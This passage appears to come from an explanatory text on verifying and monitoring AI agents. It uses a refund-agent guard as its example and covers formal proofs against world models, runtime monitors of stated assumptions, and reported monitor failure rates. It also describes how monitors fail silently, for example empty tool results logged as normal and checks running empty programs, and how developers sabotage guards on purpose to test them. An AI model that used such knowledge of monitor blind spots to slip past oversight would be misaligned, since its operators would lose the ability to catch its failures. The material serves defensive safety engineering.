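A property that covers more of an agent's effects needs a model that describes more of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The refund proof is a very small example of this approach.

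Andrew Dickson disputed the approach later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through a model. For the threats that worry people most, he expects an adequate model to be too complex to build and the current state of the world to be too hard to measure precisely.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to represent uncertainty about what will happen rather than predict it exactly. An over-approximation, like the refund model, is a simple way to do this. Engineers can also change the surroundings to fit the model, for example by requiring clerks to use the guard.

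This answers part of the objection well, but allowing more possibilities makes useful properties harder to prove. A traffic model in which any vehicle can do anything at any moment covers real traffic, but in that model no car can safely leave its parking space. The approach works only when a model can include what really happens and still rule out enough for some useful behaviour to be provably safe.

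Such models exist for payment limits, because a few rules about requests and ledgers cover everything that matters. Building one for school buses is much harder, because it has to cover cameras, remote assistants and unusual streets. Nobody has a comparable model of the harm a message can do to its reader, which LeanGuard's rules did not cover. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about an agent's effects on people's health or beliefs, but weak against guarantees about which tool calls a guard will allow.

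### Monitoring assumptions and sabotaging guards

When developers cannot prove an assumption, they can monitor it while the agent runs. The refund proof depends on three facts about the guard's surroundings, and a program could test each by regularly comparing the guard's records with the payment provider's ledger.

| Assumption | Evidence that it has failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the guard | A payment in the ledger with no matching request | The clerk refunds 80 euros by hand |
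| One request moves money at most once | Two payments for the same request | The network delivers a request twice |
| A refund recorded as failed never pays out | A payment for a request that the guard has removed | The code records a timeout as a failure |

Such a monitor might detect the problem only after money has gone out, but it can stop further refunds on that order. If the clerk's payment appears in the ledger before the agent makes its own request, the monitor can prevent the double refund.

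Dubey tested a monitor for another common assumption, that each tool returns a result in an expected form. The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which the researcher had corrupted the information given to the agent. It nearly always raised the alarm within one step. It cannot catch a wrong value in the right form, such as a ledger that shows 0 euros refunded when the true figure is 80.

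Monitors that learn what normal behaviour looks like can stop working after an update. One that Dubey had calibrated on a Qwen model did little better than chance on a Llama model and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, but it worked well again after recalibration. The simple programs that checked totals and required calls needed no changes for the Llama model. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in the ten successful runs. This favours monitors that directly test a stated assumption, at least where developers can write one.

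A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In the longest of Wu's incidents, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backups and some of the tools the operators used to investigate. The blocked tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A monitor therefore has to report "could not check" separately from "found nothing wrong". It also has to be able to raise an alarm without relying on the system it watches.

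The most direct way to find a check that isn't working is to break something on purpose and see whether the check reports it. Wu's operators did this with every new check. Once, a new check didn't report the fault it was meant to catch, and they discovered that the program running the checks had been looking in the wrong place for the code of 67 of them. For months it had run an empty program each time and recorded a pass.

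Developers of the refund agent could sabotage both the running system and the proof:

- Make a test payment service pay and then time out. The guard should keep the refund pending and deny a second request.
- Send a refund around the guard in the test system. The monitor should report a payment with no matching request.
- Remove the pending total from the guard's rule in the model. The proof should now fail, and a model checker should find a double refund.
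- Delete the requirement that amounts be positive. The proof should fail at the dispatch step.

If a proof still succeeds after developers remove the repair from the model, the property is too weak or the model excludes the original failure. Moon and Varshney's damaged proofs were a similar check, although they missed the property about an empty list.

Sabotage tests only the faults that someone thinks to introduce. Wu's operators tried 16, ten from past incidents and six from suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators added new checks in response to the first attempt. The operators' best way to find faults that nobody had imagined was to have a person read what the agent sent. This reading uncovered about 70% of the silent failures, and the operators now set aside 30 minutes a week for it.
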